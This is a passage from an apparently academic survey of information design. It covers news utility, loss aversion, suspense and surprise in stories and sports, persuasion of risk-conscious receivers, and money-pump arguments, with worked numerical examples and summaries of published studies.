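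Loss aversion also affects how much hope the controller should offer. In a two-period case with a prior of 10%, suppose good news of size x raises the agent's utility by 2x − x². If bad news of size x lowers her utility by the same amount, the best policy raises her chance to about 52% before the final step. If bad news lowers it by 3x − x², the best policy raises her chance to about 71%. Small hopes that often come to nothing are too painful in the second case, so the controller should raise her hopes less often but further.

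Whether a policy delivers good news gradually depends on which outcome the receiver wants. Duraj and He imagine a televised debate that candidate A loses as soon as she makes a gaffe. Each minute without one is slightly good news for her supporters, so they watch live unless they are too loss-averse. Her opponent's supporters would be slightly disappointed each minute, so they prefer to read the result the next morning. The two groups can make different choices even if they have the same attitudes to news. Loss aversion alone does not predict that a person would switch between watching and not watching when her favorite changes. Nor does a taste for suspense, which ranks a single announcement last.

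A producer can use this theory to design a game show. In one format, the contestant must win five easy rounds, each with an 87% chance. In the other, she needs to win only one of five hard rounds, each with a 13% chance. Either way, she wins the prize about half the time. For an audience rooting for her, the first format delivers gradual good news and the second delivers gradual bad news. Duraj and He note that most real shows resemble the first. This is weak support for the theory, since producers may also prefer easy rounds so that viewers can play along at home. An experiment by Gul and colleagues is more direct evidence that people like gradual good news with decisive bad news, but other experiments have given mixed results.

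### The temptation to give false hope

All of these policies require the controller to commit to them in advance. Duraj and He also consider a controller that knows the outcome from the start, cannot commit, and sends messages that the receiver cannot check. This controller wants only to maximize the receiver's total news utility.

In the two-period example with equal weights on gains and losses, the policy of gradual good news requires a controller that knows the agent has lost to tell her immediately two-thirds of the time and raise her hopes the rest of the time. But once the controller knows she has lost, telling her immediately would give her a utility of −0.71, while raising her hopes before she learns the truth would give her −0.37. A kind controller would therefore always raise her hopes. She knows this, so she learns nothing from a hopeful message and still puts her chance of winning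 at 50% until she sees the outcome.

Adding more dates does not help. No message can be believed on the last date before the outcome, so the date before that becomes the last one on which a message could matter. The same argument applies to that date, and so on back to the start. Duraj and He prove that an agent who is not loss-averse never does better than if the controller said nothing.

The controller and the receiver can have a conflict of interest even though they share the same goal, because the receiver cannot choose to believe whatever is most pleasant. Duraj and He compare the situation to a game with an obvious conflict, in which the receiver earns money for accurate guesses about the outcome and the controller earns money when those guesses change in pleasant ways. The conflict does not arise for a loss-averse receiver without diminishing sensitivity, because the best policy for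 her is a single announcement, which the controller can achieve by staying quiet until the outcome is known.

Because of the credibility problem, a controller that cannot commit may be unable to change the agent's choice. In the example with equal weights, gradual good news makes the gamble worth 0.70, but without commitment it is worth only 0.50, so the agent takes the sure 0.6. A controller may avoid the problem by disclosing evidence that it cannot fake. Bob's calls reassure him because what he hears depends on his relative's health, not her kindness.

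Loss aversion can also restore credibility, because it worsens the disappointment that follows false hope, but it has to be fairly strong. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the truth gives an agent who has lost −1.59 and false hope of 75% gives her −1.45, so the controller is still tempted to mislead her. In this example, messages become credible only if losses count more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times as much as gains. Above that level, there is a hopeful belief at which the extra disappointment exactly cancels the pleasure of the hope. The controller is then indifferent between giving hope and telling the truth when the agent has lost, and is willing to mix them in the proportion that makes hopeful messages believable. The hopeful belief is about 95% if losses count 2.5 times as much as gains and 78% if they count 3 times as much.

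A more loss-averse receiver can be better off. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, nothing the controller says is credible, and her expected news utility is −0.49. If they count 2.5 times as much, the controller can credibly convey some good news early, and her expected news utility rises to −0.44. If the controller could commit in advance, more loss aversion would always make her worse off.

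When messages are credible over several dates, good news tends to come in increasingly large pieces. A little extra disappointment hurts an agent less when she is already hopeful, because she already faces a larger disappointment if the news turns out bad. Falsely raising her hopes by the same amount as before would therefore tempt the controller more. To remove the temptation, each hopeful message has to raise her belief by more than the last one did.

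In an example from Duraj and He, the agent's prior probability of a good outcome is 1/3. Good news of size x raises her utility by 2x − x², and bad news of size x lowers it by 2.1x − 0.2x². Successive hopeful messages can raise her probability of a good outcome to 37.5%, 43.8%, 53.1%, 67.2% and 88.3%. A sixth would have to raise it above 100%, so the controller can send at most five, however many dates it has. When the truth is bad, the controller still sends the first hopeful message with probability 5/6.

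## Suspense and surprise

News utility depends on which outcome the receiver wants. A mystery reader may not mind who committed the murder but would still be annoyed if a friend told her before she opened the book. Ely and colleagues model people like her, who enjoy having their beliefs change in either direction. A controller can reward them by choosing when and by how much their beliefs change.

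### Two utility functions

Suspense is what an applicant feels before she opens a letter from her favorite college, and surprise is what she feels if a second letter then withdraws the offer. In the model, the controller discloses the state over T periods, and the receiver's utility takes one of two forms:

Utility from suspense = sum over periods of u(expected value of Σ (next belief − current belief)²)

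Utility from surprise = sum over periods of u(Σ (current belief − previous belief)²)

Here Σ sums the squared changes over all possible states. The function u is increasing and strictly concave, with u(0) = 0. In the baseline version, u is the square root, so suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief and surprise is the distance the belief has just moved.

Surprise depends only on what happened, but suspense also depends on what might have happened. A free kick that misses may hardly change the odds of a football match, even though the crowd was in suspense before it was taken.

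Ely and colleagues justify the concave u by comparing two novels. One reveals clues throughout, and the other names the murderer in a single chapter and reveals nothing in the rest. A reader who wants suspense would like them equally if u were a straight line, but prefers the first if u is concave.

The receiver may also care about the outcome, as a sports fan does. For given odds, adding a utility for each outcome to either formula doesn't change the best disclosure policy.

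### A fixed budget of variance

Suppose the reader wonders whether the main character is guilty. With only two states, any rise in the reader's belief in guilt is matched by an equal fall in the belief in innocence, so we can track the belief in guilt alone. Tracking one belief instead of both scales every total below by the same factor.

A Bayesian cannot predict which way her belief will move next, so each change is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the whole move from the prior to the truth. If she starts with probability p and ends at 0 or 1, this total is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at even odds. It is the same for every policy that reveals the truth by the end. A policy that maximizes suspense always reveals the truth by the end, because a fully revealing last signal adds suspense without reducing any that came before.

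The controller therefore has a fixed budget of variance and can only decide when to spend it. Because u is concave, it should spend the same amount in every period, whatever has happened so far. After t of T periods, the remaining uncertainty b(1 − b) at her current belief b must equal the fraction (T − t)/T of the original p(1 − p). With an even prior, two beliefs satisfy this:

b = 1/2 ± 1/2 × √(t/T).

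Each of these beliefs lies between the two possible beliefs for the next period, so some signal can always move her belief from one pair to the next.

### A mystery in four chapters

With four chapters and even odds, the reader's belief in guilt follows this pattern.

| Chapter | Her belief in guilt afterward | Chance that the chapter reverses her opinion | Size of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
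| 1 | 75% or 25% | none formed yet | |
| 2 | 85% or 15% | 14.6% | 60 points |
| 3 | 93% or 7% | 9.2% | 79 points |
| 4 | 100% or 0% | 6.7% | 93 points |

The averaging constraint determines the chance of a reversal. A reader who is at 75% after the first chapter will move to either 85.4% or 14.6%. These average to 75% only if the drop to 14.6% has a probability of (85.4 − 75) ÷ (85.4 − 14.6), or 14.6%. The same calculation gives 9.2% for the third chapter and 6.7% for the last. Reversals become rarer and more dramatic as the book goes on.

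To write such a book, the author needs a first clue that points to the truth 75% of the time. If the clue suggests guilt, the second chapter should confirm it with probability 97% if the character is guilty and 50% if he is innocent. About 72% of the author's books will have no reversal, but their readers feel as much suspense as readers of the others, because a reversal was always possible.

In each chapter the variance is 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25 and total suspense over four chapters is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If one chapter reveals everything, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the other chapters add nothing, so the total is 0.5. With the square-root formula, spreading the news over T chapters multiplies suspense by √T, so four chapters double it and nine would triple it. The pattern of beliefs is the same for any strictly concave u, so the author does not need to know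 exactly how concave the reader's taste is.

A loss-averse person prefers a single announcement in the simplest news-utility model, but here it is the worst of the policies that reveal the truth by the end. Duraj and He point out that a taste for suspense also applies equally to good and bad news, so it gives no reason to prefer gradual good news to gradual bad news.

### Even odds and other ways to raise suspense

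The budget p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, the budget is 0.09, and the most suspense any policy can produce is √0.09 ÷ √0.25 = 60% of the maximum in an even contest.

Adding games to a playoff series gives it more periods but also makes the better team more likely to win, which limits how far a sports league can raise suspense this way. Ely and colleagues calculate the series length that maximizes both suspense and surprise. If the better team wins each game with probability 60%, the best series has up to 23 games. At 70%, the best length is five, and at 80% it is a single game.

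Ely and colleagues prove that when two candidates compete in a series of winner-take-all state primaries, the order of the primaries does not change the expected suspense or the expected surprise, as long as it does not affect who wins each state. Similarly, a game show does not increase its total expected suspense or surprise by putting the rounds worth the most points last.

No common sport produces the four-chapter pattern. Under the best policy, uncertainty falls steadily, but in football the trailing team can equalize, which makes the result more uncertain. In a game with the right pattern, the last team to score would win, and the goal would shrink as time passed.

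With three or more possible outcomes, the controller can choose among equally good policies. A novelist, for example, can keep every suspect plausible until the last page or eliminate them one at a time, as long as the remaining uncertainty falls at the same steady rate.

### Policies for surprise

Surprise is harder to maximize, and the solution depends on u. Ely and colleagues solve the baseline case with two states, in which surprise is the distance the belief moves. With an even prior and two periods, the best policy moves the belief to 75% or 25% and then reveals the truth.

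With three periods, it starts the same way. In the second period, a belief of 75% moves to 100% or 50% with equal odds, and a belief of 25% moves to 0% or 50% with equal odds. The third period resolves any remaining uncertainty. The table compares this policy with the others, using the baseline formulas.

| Policy over three periods | Expected suspense | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One announcement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
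| Best for suspense | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Best for surprise | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Half the time, the policy that is best for surprise resolves all the uncertainty one period early. The controller accepts some dull endings to get a chance of bringing the belief back to 50%, where it can again move a long way.

The two policies diverge further as the number of periods grows. With many periods left, the surprise-maximizing controller moves the belief up and down a little at a time. Over 100 periods, these movements add up to about 4. The suspense-maximizing policy moves the belief smoothly, with rare, large reversals, and its movements add up to about 0.9. Ely and colleagues compare the surprise policy to basketball, where teams score every minute, and the suspense policy to football, where goals are rare and a single one can change the likely outcome.

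A controller that doesn't know whether a receiver enjoys suspense or surprise should probably choose a policy close to the one that maximizes surprise. Ely and colleagues computed the possible combinations of the two and found that maximizing surprise sacrifices only a little suspense, whereas maximizing suspense sacrifices a lot of surprise.

### The temptation to cut the dull games

In the three-period plan, the receiver's belief moves a total distance of 0.5 if the truth comes out early and 1 if it does not. A controller that wants to surprise the receiver would therefore prefer that the truth never come out early. But if the receiver knew that a belief of 75% would always fall back to 50%, she would not believe 75% in the first place, so the controller would undermine its own messages, as the kind controller does by giving false hope.

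Ely and colleagues show that without commitment, every path that can occur must produce the same surprise. One of those paths goes directly from the prior to the truth, so the receiver gets no more surprise than she would from a single announcement. A television channel that reruns only matches with great comebacks has this problem, because its viewers expect the comeback. So does a fan who records matches and asks a friend which ones are worth watching.

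A controller that maximizes suspense does not face this temptation, because every path gives the receiver the same total suspense. The temptation is also largely absent in live sport, since a team that is far ahead will not let its opponents catch up to entertain the audience.

### Changing a choice

Suppose a receiver can take a sure payoff of 0.7 or a gamble with an even chance of a prize worth 1, and each unit of suspense is worth 0.3 to her. If the controller will announce the result all at once, the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, so she takes the sure payoff. If the controller promises the four-step policy, the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.80, so she gambles.

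A controller can also use suspense to hold the agent's attention. Suppose she has nothing to decide, each minute of watching lowers her utility by 0.05, and each unit of suspense raises it by 1. To keep her watching, the controller has to move her belief with a standard deviation of 0.05 each minute, which uses 0.05² = 0.0025 of the variance budget. With an even prior, the budget is 0.25 and lasts 100 minutes. The controller can spread reversals over exactly 100 minutes, or it can reveal the truth with probability 1% each minute, which holds her for 100 minutes on average. If her time were twice as valuable, each minute would need four times the variance, and she would stay for 25 minutes.

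These are the same two kinds of policy that keep a viewer waiting for useful information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a policy is best for keeping someone who enjoys suspense waiting if and only if, at a suitably adjusted cost of waiting, it is also best for a controller who cannot commit to future disclosures and wants to keep someone who needs the information for a decision waiting. The person who enjoys suspense is rewarded while she waits, so she does not have to trust the controller to reward her at the end.

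The formulas overstate how much suspense a controller can create. Total suspense grows with √T, so a controller could raise it without limit by splitting the same news over more periods. Ely and colleagues call this feature unappealing and suggest dividing the total by √T when the length of a period is arbitrary, or subtracting the value of the receiver's time. They also note that a tennis match in fast-forward would be less enjoyable, although the formula would give it the same value.

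### Preferring a match one might lose

Ely and colleagues take the odds as given. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) study an agent who enjoys surprise and can choose the odds herself. In their model, an opposing forecaster tries to predict the outcome. The agent's utility is her ordinary expected utility plus the smallest expected error the forecaster can achieve. The forecaster can predict a certain outcome perfectly, so certainty adds no utility from surprise.

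In their sports example, a fan gets 1 if her team wins and −1 if it loses. If the team wins with probability p, her expected utility from the result is 2p − 1. The forecaster's best guess is the average, and his expected squared error is the variance, 4p(1 − p). With γ measuring her taste for surprise, her total utility is

V(p) = 2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p).

If γ is at most 1/2, she wants her team to be certain of winning. If γ is higher, her favorite probability of winning is 1/2 + 1/(4γ). With γ = 1, she likes a 75% chance best, which gives her 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, compared with 1 for certain victory. She likes an even match as much as certain victory, and any probability in between more than either. She therefore chooses a risky option over a sure one that is at least as good in every outcome.

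A controller can reverse this choice by ensuring that she will learn the result beforehand. If only suspense during the match counts, the 75% match is then worth just 0.5 to her, so she prefers the certain victory.

Adding a better option can even lead such an agent to risk a worse outcome. With γ = 1 and a choice between −1 and 0, she takes 0 for sure. If 1 is also available and she can randomize freely, her best choice is a gamble with a 75% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of −1.

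Her attitude to early news depends on when she enjoys suspense most. Corrao and colleagues study a gamble that resolves over two periods, with a weight on the suspense in each. If nearly all the weight is on the last period, she prefers to learn nothing until then, even when the information is free. If nearly all of it is on the first, she wants to learn everything in that period. For weights in between, she may want a partial hint. With equal weights, even odds and a strictly concave taste for suspense, the best hint moves her belief to 85% or 15%, as in the two-period version of Ely and colleagues' policy.

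### Mistakes on purpose

When such an agent has a decision to make, knowing the right answer makes her winnings too predictable. Corrao and colleagues consider someone who wins b dollars if she picks the correct one of two equally likely answers, and nothing otherwise. She can learn the answer for free. If she picks correctly with probability r, her utility is

b × r + γ × b² × r(1 − r).

She always answers correctly if γb is at most 1. Above that, her optimal accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2γb). With γ = 0.1, she always answers correctly for a prize of up to $10, but is right only 75% of the time for $20 and 55% for $100. She knows the answer but sometimes gets it wrong on purpose, because the value of the surprise grows with the square of the prize, while the value of being correct grows only in proportion to it.

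If information is costly, she also makes mistakes at very low stakes, because the prize is too small to justify learning the answer. Her accuracy therefore rises with the prize up to a point and then falls.

She may even want information that no expected-utility maximizer would use. Suppose conditions are good or bad with equal odds, and good conditions add 1 to her payoff. She also chooses between an action that adds 1 and one that adds nothing, so the first is always better. With γ = 2 and no information, she randomizes and takes the better action three times in four, for an average payoff of 1.25. If a controller truthfully tells her the conditions, she takes the better action when they are good and the worse one when they are bad. Her payoff is then either 2 or 0, which is more exciting, but the average falls to 1.

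The prediction about high stakes is hard to believe. Few people would throw away a 45% chance of $100 for the thrill, and the formula implies that they would be even more careless with $10,000. Ely and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a person loses her taste for entertainment when the stakes are very high, such as when she is waiting for the outcome of an operation. Corrao and colleagues cite experiments in which people deliberately randomize. This fits a taste for surprise, but it doesn't show that people make costly mistakes when they know the right answer. The model may describe an artificial learning agent better than it describes people if the agent's designers reward it for surprise whatever the stakes.

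### Suspense in a card game

Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), in *The critical moment is coming*, tested the suspense formula with a game like blackjack. The 263 participants, recruited online, drew cards from a small deck whose contents they knew. Before each draw, they saw two candidate cards and rated their suspense from 1 to 5. They then spun a wheel that seemed to choose between the cards, though the experimenters had fixed the cards in advance.

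Some participants lost as soon as their total reached a limit, and others lost only if it was too high at the end. Since some cards had negative values, a total could go over the limit and come back. The same sequence of cards could therefore be suspenseful under one rule and dull under the other. Li and colleagues used a computer to search for sequences for which the formula predicted large differences.

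The differences in reported suspense between the two rules correlated at 0.80 with the predicted differences. This is good evidence that people respond to what they expect to learn, because they saw the same cards under both rules.

Li and colleagues then compared seven formulas. The average absolute change in the chance of winning fit 131 participants best, while the variance fit only 7 best. Current uncertainty was the best fit for 52, and closeness to the losing limit for 40. Li and colleagues suggest that variance may not be the most natural measure of suspense. But each spin had two equally likely results, so the average absolute change equals the standard deviation, which Ely and colleagues use in their baseline formula. The result therefore counts against the raw variance but not against the baseline.

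A controller would need to know which of the two formulas is right. If suspense is the average absolute change, it equals expected surprise, and the best policy uses many small movements. If it is the standard deviation, rare, large reversals are better. *Entertainment Demand from Expectations* (Kaplan and Zorrilla, 2022), a study of television ratings for basketball, defines the two terms so that suspense is always expected surprise. A test to distinguish the formulas would need draws with unequal odds.

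*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2021), a longer study, reports that most simpler rules cannot explain how suspense rises and falls across a wide range of games. But ratings measure feelings rather than choices, so they do not show that anyone would give something up for more suspense.

Ely and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Christenfeld and Leavitt that seems to contradict the theory, because readers preferred stories with spoilers. They point out that this happened only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text, so the readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

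### What audiences do

Television viewers can switch off at any moment, so audience size is a better guide to their choices. In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) analyzed close to 50,000 minutes of audience data from English Premier League football. They found that suspense and surprise attract viewers, as does shock, which they define as the gap between the current odds and those before the match. All three still mattered when they controlled for a standard measure of how uncertain the result was.

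*Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of other sports, whose results are less consistent. In the football data, suspense had a much larger effect than surprise. In 80 tennis matches, surprise had two to five times the effect of suspense. In 104 professional matches of the video game Counter-Strike, suspense attracted viewers, but surprise made little difference. An eye-tracking study of Japanese baseball found that viewers paid more attention during suspenseful moments but watched the commercials more closely after surprising ones.

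None of these studies assigned suspense at random. The minutes in which the odds might change are also those with attacks on goal, excited commentary and messages from friends, which could explain some of the audience's response. The studies do agree that audiences respond to how a match unfolds, which league organizers can influence. Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025), in *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*, simulated matches between equal teams. When they raised the average number of goals per team from 0.5 to 2.5, a match's suspense score fell from 6.89 to 6.03 and its surprise score rose from 1.17 to 1.74. A rule that makes scoring easier could therefore please fans who prefer surprise but bore those who prefer suspense.

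Flepp and colleagues also measured suspense and surprise in more than 25,000 real matches. The average match had less suspense than their simulated matches between equal teams, mainly because of games involving the top teams, while surprise was within the simulated range.

Gandhi and colleagues studied players instead of spectators. They estimated each team's chance of winning in every minute of 2.8 million matches of the video game League of Legends, and recorded whether each player started another match within an hour. Players were more likely to do so after more suspenseful matches, an association that was stronger among losers, but less likely after more surprising ones. Suspense and surprise are hard to separate because their averages had a correlation of 0.87 across matches.

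They then used these estimates to search for the way of revealing the winner that would lead the most players to play again. The best version reveals more in the first five minutes and less later. They predict that it would increase the share who play again by 43% of the difference between winners and losers. Since 59.6% of winners and 58.8% of losers played again, the predicted gain is less than half a percentage point. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this prediction by changing the game.

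## A controller with its own aims: what it can gain and what limits it

The prosecutor gets convictions by choosing what the judge learns before she decides. If the receiver cares when uncertainty resolves, a controller can make this earlier signal more effective by also promising her when she will learn the outcome afterward.

### A signal and a date

The receiver from the Monday gamble wants news early because her φ(x) = x²/100. She can have a safe $60 or a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and this time p starts at 0.3. The controller earns a commission whenever she gambles. It can run a test on Monday before she chooses, and promise her the gamble's result on Tuesday or on Friday, when the money arrives.

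If the result will come late, she compares φ(100p) with φ(60), so she gambles when p is at least 0.6. If it will come early, she compares 100p with 36, so she gambles when p is at least 0.36. Since p is only 0.3, she won't gamble without a test in either case. As in the prosecutor's case, the best test has a bad result that is conclusive and a good result that raises p exactly to her threshold. By the averaging constraint, the probability of a good result is then 0.3 divided by the threshold.

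| Promised date | Lowest p at which she gambles | Losing gambles that pass the test | How often she gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.60 | 20 of 70 | 50% |
| Tuesday | 0.36 | about 53 of 70 | 83% |

To get the same 83% with a Friday result, the controller would have to raise the prize from $100 to $167, whereas the Tuesday promise may require no more than a phone call.

The test leaves her average winnings at $60 if the result comes on Friday, the same as if she always played safe, but lowers them to $40 if it comes on Tuesday. She is no worse off by her own standard, because her average score is 36 with or without the test. If the controller also pays out the winnings, it keeps the $20 difference.

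The promise helps the controller even if she doubts it. If she thinks there is an even chance that the Tuesday call will come, whatever the result, her threshold is about 0.485 and she gambles 62% of the time. But the call is due after she has chosen, when the controller has nothing more to gain from her. If calling is any trouble and nothing binds the controller to its promise, she should expect no call, and she goes back to gambling 50% of the time.

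The same method works on someone who would rather wait to learn the outcome. With φ(x) = 10√x and a safe option of $40, she gambles if p is at least 0.4 when the controller will stay silent until Friday, but p must be at least 0.63 when it will tell her on Tuesday. The best test gets her to gamble 75% of the time with late disclosure and 47% with early disclosure.

### When a recommendation is not enough

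In these examples, the controller could replace the test result with the advice "gamble" or "play safe", because the receiver gambles at every belief above a threshold. Such advice can fail if a receiver makes the same choice at two beliefs but a different one in between, like the viewer who skips the match only when she is nearly sure who won.

A preference about when news arrives can produce this pattern. Suppose the receiver who likes early news is choosing between two tickets on a match. The first pays $100 if the home team wins, and she hears the result on Tuesday. The second pays $110 if the home team wins and $10 if it loses, but she doesn't hear the result until Friday. At even odds the first ticket scores 50 and the second scores φ(60) = 36, so she takes the first, although the second pays $10 more whatever happens. If she is already nearly sure of the result, early news matters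 little to her and she takes the second.

A controller that wants to sell the second ticket can give her a hint that either raises her estimate of the home team's chance to 80% or lowers it to 1%. She buys the second ticket either way. If the controller instead advised her to buy the second ticket in both cases, she would still think the odds were even and would buy the first.

Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, study this problem for a controller with its own aims. They call a receiver *risk-conscious* if her utility from an action can depend nonlinearly on her belief. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, in which utility is nonlinear in money but linear in probabilities.

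Their main numerical example can be told as a story about a restaurant that serves one of four equally likely set menus, three of which a diner likes. She hates not knowing what to expect, so she comes only if at least two-thirds sure of getting a particular menu that she likes. She stays home if the chef says nothing, and comes three days in four if he always announces the menu truthfully.

The chef can do better by announcing the menu truthfully when she likes it and naming one of the other three at random when she doesn't. Each announcement is then right 75% of the time. She knows this, and it is enough for her to come every day.

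This policy needs three messages, although she has only two actions. A message that makes her two-thirds sure of one menu can occur at most (1/4) ÷ (2/3) = 3/8 of the time. If the chef had only two messages, they could not both be this convincing, because together they would cover at most 3/4 of all days. At least one would leave her at home, so she would come at most 3/8 of the time. Merging all three messages into "come" would tell her nothing, and she would never come.

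Anunrojwong and colleagues use the term *full persuasion* for cases where the receiver takes the controller's favorite action in every state. The controller can get an expected-utility maximizer to take the same action in every state only if she would take it without any information. A risk-conscious receiver can be fully persuaded if the prior is an average of beliefs at which she would take the controller's favorite action. The controller may need as many different messages as there are states to induce that single action.

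The controller can find the best policy by first working out, for each action, the beliefs at which the receiver would choose it and all the averages of those beliefs. The controller then has to divide the prior among these enlarged sets. This is a convex program, which computers can often solve efficiently. If the receiver has two actions and dislikes uncertainty about the action the controller wants, each signal needs only to reveal the state or leave the receiver unsure between two states.

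Anunrojwong and colleagues apply this to a queue that arriving customers cannot see. Suppose serving a customer takes one minute on average, and a newcomer joins only if her expected time in the system plus 2.5 times its standard deviation is at most 7.5 minutes. The operator wants as many customers as possible to join.

| Signal | People ahead of her | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 0 (76%) or 4 (24%) | 1.97 minutes |
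| Join 2 | 0 (59%) or 3 (41%) | 2.24 minutes |
| Join 3 | 1 (64%) or 3 (36%) | 2.72 minutes |
| Join 4 | 2 (93%) or 3 (7%) | 3.07 minutes |
| Leave | 4 (76%) or 5 (24%) | 5.24 minutes |

Each "join" signal makes joining barely acceptable to customers. The shortest expected time comes with the most uncertainty, and the longest with the least. If the operator merged the four signals into one, the added uncertainty would drive customers away. The operator can announce the expected times instead of using abstract labels.

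A receiver with nonlinear utility may not have an unusual taste. Anunrojwong and colleagues point out that an expected-utility maximizer behaves this way if she will learn more and decide again later, like someone buying data for a future decision. A controller may mistake the value of a later choice for a taste for information, as with Ergin and Sarver's hidden actions.

### Changing how cautious she is

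So far the receiver's attitude to risk has been fixed. In *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, Shutian Liu (2026) studies a controller whose signals also change how cautious the receiver is. The receiver measures risk by *average value-at-risk*, the average of the worst *x*% of possible losses. When she later learns the state, she changes *x* so that her evaluations before and after learning it are consistent.

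In his example, a system is equally likely to be steady, with a loss of 52 or 28, or volatile, with a loss of 60 or 0. The two losses in each state are equally likely. The receiver starts by averaging the worst two-thirds of her losses. Without a signal, she ends up averaging the worst five-sixths in the steady state and the worst half in the volatile state, where she therefore counts only the loss of 60.

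| What the controller does | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 51.2 |
| Reveals the state | 45.5 |
| Sends the most alarming signal | 51.5 |

The actual average loss is 35 in every case. To raise perceived risk as far as possible, the controller sometimes reveals that the system is steady and otherwise leaves her thinking it is volatile with probability 2/3. This raises perceived risk only slightly above its level under silence. Always revealing the state lowers it by a much larger amount, because she no longer concentrates her caution on the volatile state. The model doesn't allow signals that rule out a state completely, so the controller can only come close to the perceived risks of 45.5 and 51.5.

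Liu suggests that an attacker might use such signals to make someone take fewer precautions. Suppose she installs a security system if her perceived risk is above 50. If she hears nothing, her perceived risk is 51.2 and she installs the system. If the attacker truthfully tells her almost exactly which state she is in, her perceived risk is close to 45 or 46 and she doesn't.

A controller cannot always gain in this way. In an application to reinsurance, Liu shows that a reinsurer gains nothing by influencing an insurer who is already cautious enough to buy coverage in both states. The model assumes a specific rule for how the receiver revises her caution, and Liu does not test whether people follow it. His example therefore shows what a controller could do to such a receiver, but it is not evidence that many exist.

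### Paying once for a date

The receiver who likes early news will pay for it. In the even gamble on $100, she would let the controller cut the prize by about $29, to $71, in return for moving the result from Friday to Tuesday. An expected-utility maximizer would not give up the $29 for earlier news. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the controller can do next.

Philosophers and economists often test preferences with a *money pump*, a series of trades through which an agent gives up, for no gain, something she could have kept. Selling her an earlier date is not a money pump, since she gets something she values. To sell it to her again, the controller would first have to move the result back to Friday, and she would agree only if she got the full prize back. As long as her taste stays the same, the controller cannot profit from moving the date back and forth.

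Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a more worrying argument in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Their agent cares whether she knows the odds. For example, she may prefer a bet on a fair coin to a bet on an urn with unknown contents, whichever result she has to bet on. They prove that there must be two bets, X and Y, and a question such that she prefers X to Y now but would no longer prefer it after learning the answer, whatever the answer was. In the coin and urn case, the question is whether the two results match.

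Suppose she holds X with a small charge and still prefers it to Y. She can pay a second charge to settle on X immediately. Otherwise she will learn the fact and then choose between X and Y. She foresees that she would switch to Y after learning the fact, so she pays the second charge to avoid learning it. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept X without paying the second charge. Elga and Gustafsson show that a similar scheme works on agents who don't look ahead.

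The ticket buyer would not pay to avoid the news, although she seems open to the same trick. At even odds she prefers the first ticket, but once she knows the result, whichever team won, she would rather have the second because it pays $10 more. If she learned the result on Tuesday and then took the second ticket, she would have either $110 or $10 and would know which, for a score of 61, compared with 50 for the first ticket. She ranked the second ticket lower because its result comes late, and the early news removes that drawback. Elga and Gustafsson rank bets only by what they pay in each state, so their argument doesn't apply to someone who also cares when she finds out.

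This defense works for an agent with Kreps-Porteus preferences because she carries out her earlier plans. The always-indifferent agent of Kubler and colleagues may abandon hers, so the Kreps-Porteus agent can be harder to money-pump, even though she looks odd for paying to hear early.

Someone whose preferences change over time is easier to exploit. Suppose a patient whose results are due on Friday pays $5 on Monday to have them on Wednesday. On Tuesday night she panics and pays $5 to move them back to Friday. She has lost $10, and her results are due on the same day as before. If she had foreseen the panic, she would have refused the first trade or looked for a way to make it final.

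*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) gives another example of how much keeping to a plan matters. A voter leans toward a new policy that is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and a politician wants her to keep the status quo. With an ordinary test, he can get her to do so at most three-quarters of the time. He could instead reveal the truth in a code without telling her what each message means. If she judges each option by its worst case, she then chooses the status quo after either message.

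But if she decides beforehand how to respond to each message, she can see that always choosing the new policy beats always choosing the status quo. Cheng proves that if the politician also judges by the worst case, the code gains him nothing against a voter who makes such a plan and keeps to it. A politician who is less averse to unknown odds than the voter can still gain in some other situations.

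### Threats to tell

A controller can also charge for staying silent. Suppose the receiver who would rather wait holds the even gamble on $100, with the result due on Friday. A controller who already knows the result threatens to tell her on Tuesday unless she gives up part of the prize. The gamble is worth a sure $50 to her if she learns the result on Friday, but only $25 if she learns it on Tuesday, so she would give up as much as half of the prize to stop him.

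This looks much more like exploitation than selling her an earlier date does, because she ends up with the date she already had and a smaller prize, and the controller has provided nothing. It can make the same threat to anyone with her taste, and it can threaten her again on Wednesday. An expected-utility maximizer would give up none of the prize to avoid the threat.

Someone defending her taste can reply that threats work on anyone who cares about anything. A man who pays a gang not to break his windows is not irrational for liking his windows. The threat may also not be credible, because once she refuses, the controller gains nothing by telling her unless it wants to frighten other people into paying. If paying once would lead to a second demand, she also has a reason to refuse the first.

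The defense seems right about her rationality, but she can still lose to a controller that knows her taste. Her loss is limited by how much the date of resolution matters to her. For the agents in the long-run risk models, that limit would be high.

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum discussion, gives several reasons why money pumps may be rare in practice. Each trade may gain too little to be worth the trouble, or people may notice and refuse. The discussion also suggests that money pumps may be common but take time, attention or affection instead of money. A controller of information would most likely take attention, as with the viewer who keeps waiting for an answer.

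### Ignoring a message and not hearing it

Persuasion cannot hurt a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer, since she can always ignore the signal. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that it also cannot hurt a receiver with one kind of biased updating, in which information changes her belief by the wrong amount. But ignoring a message is not enough to protect someone who dreads news, because hearing it already hurts, so she needs a way to avoid receiving it.

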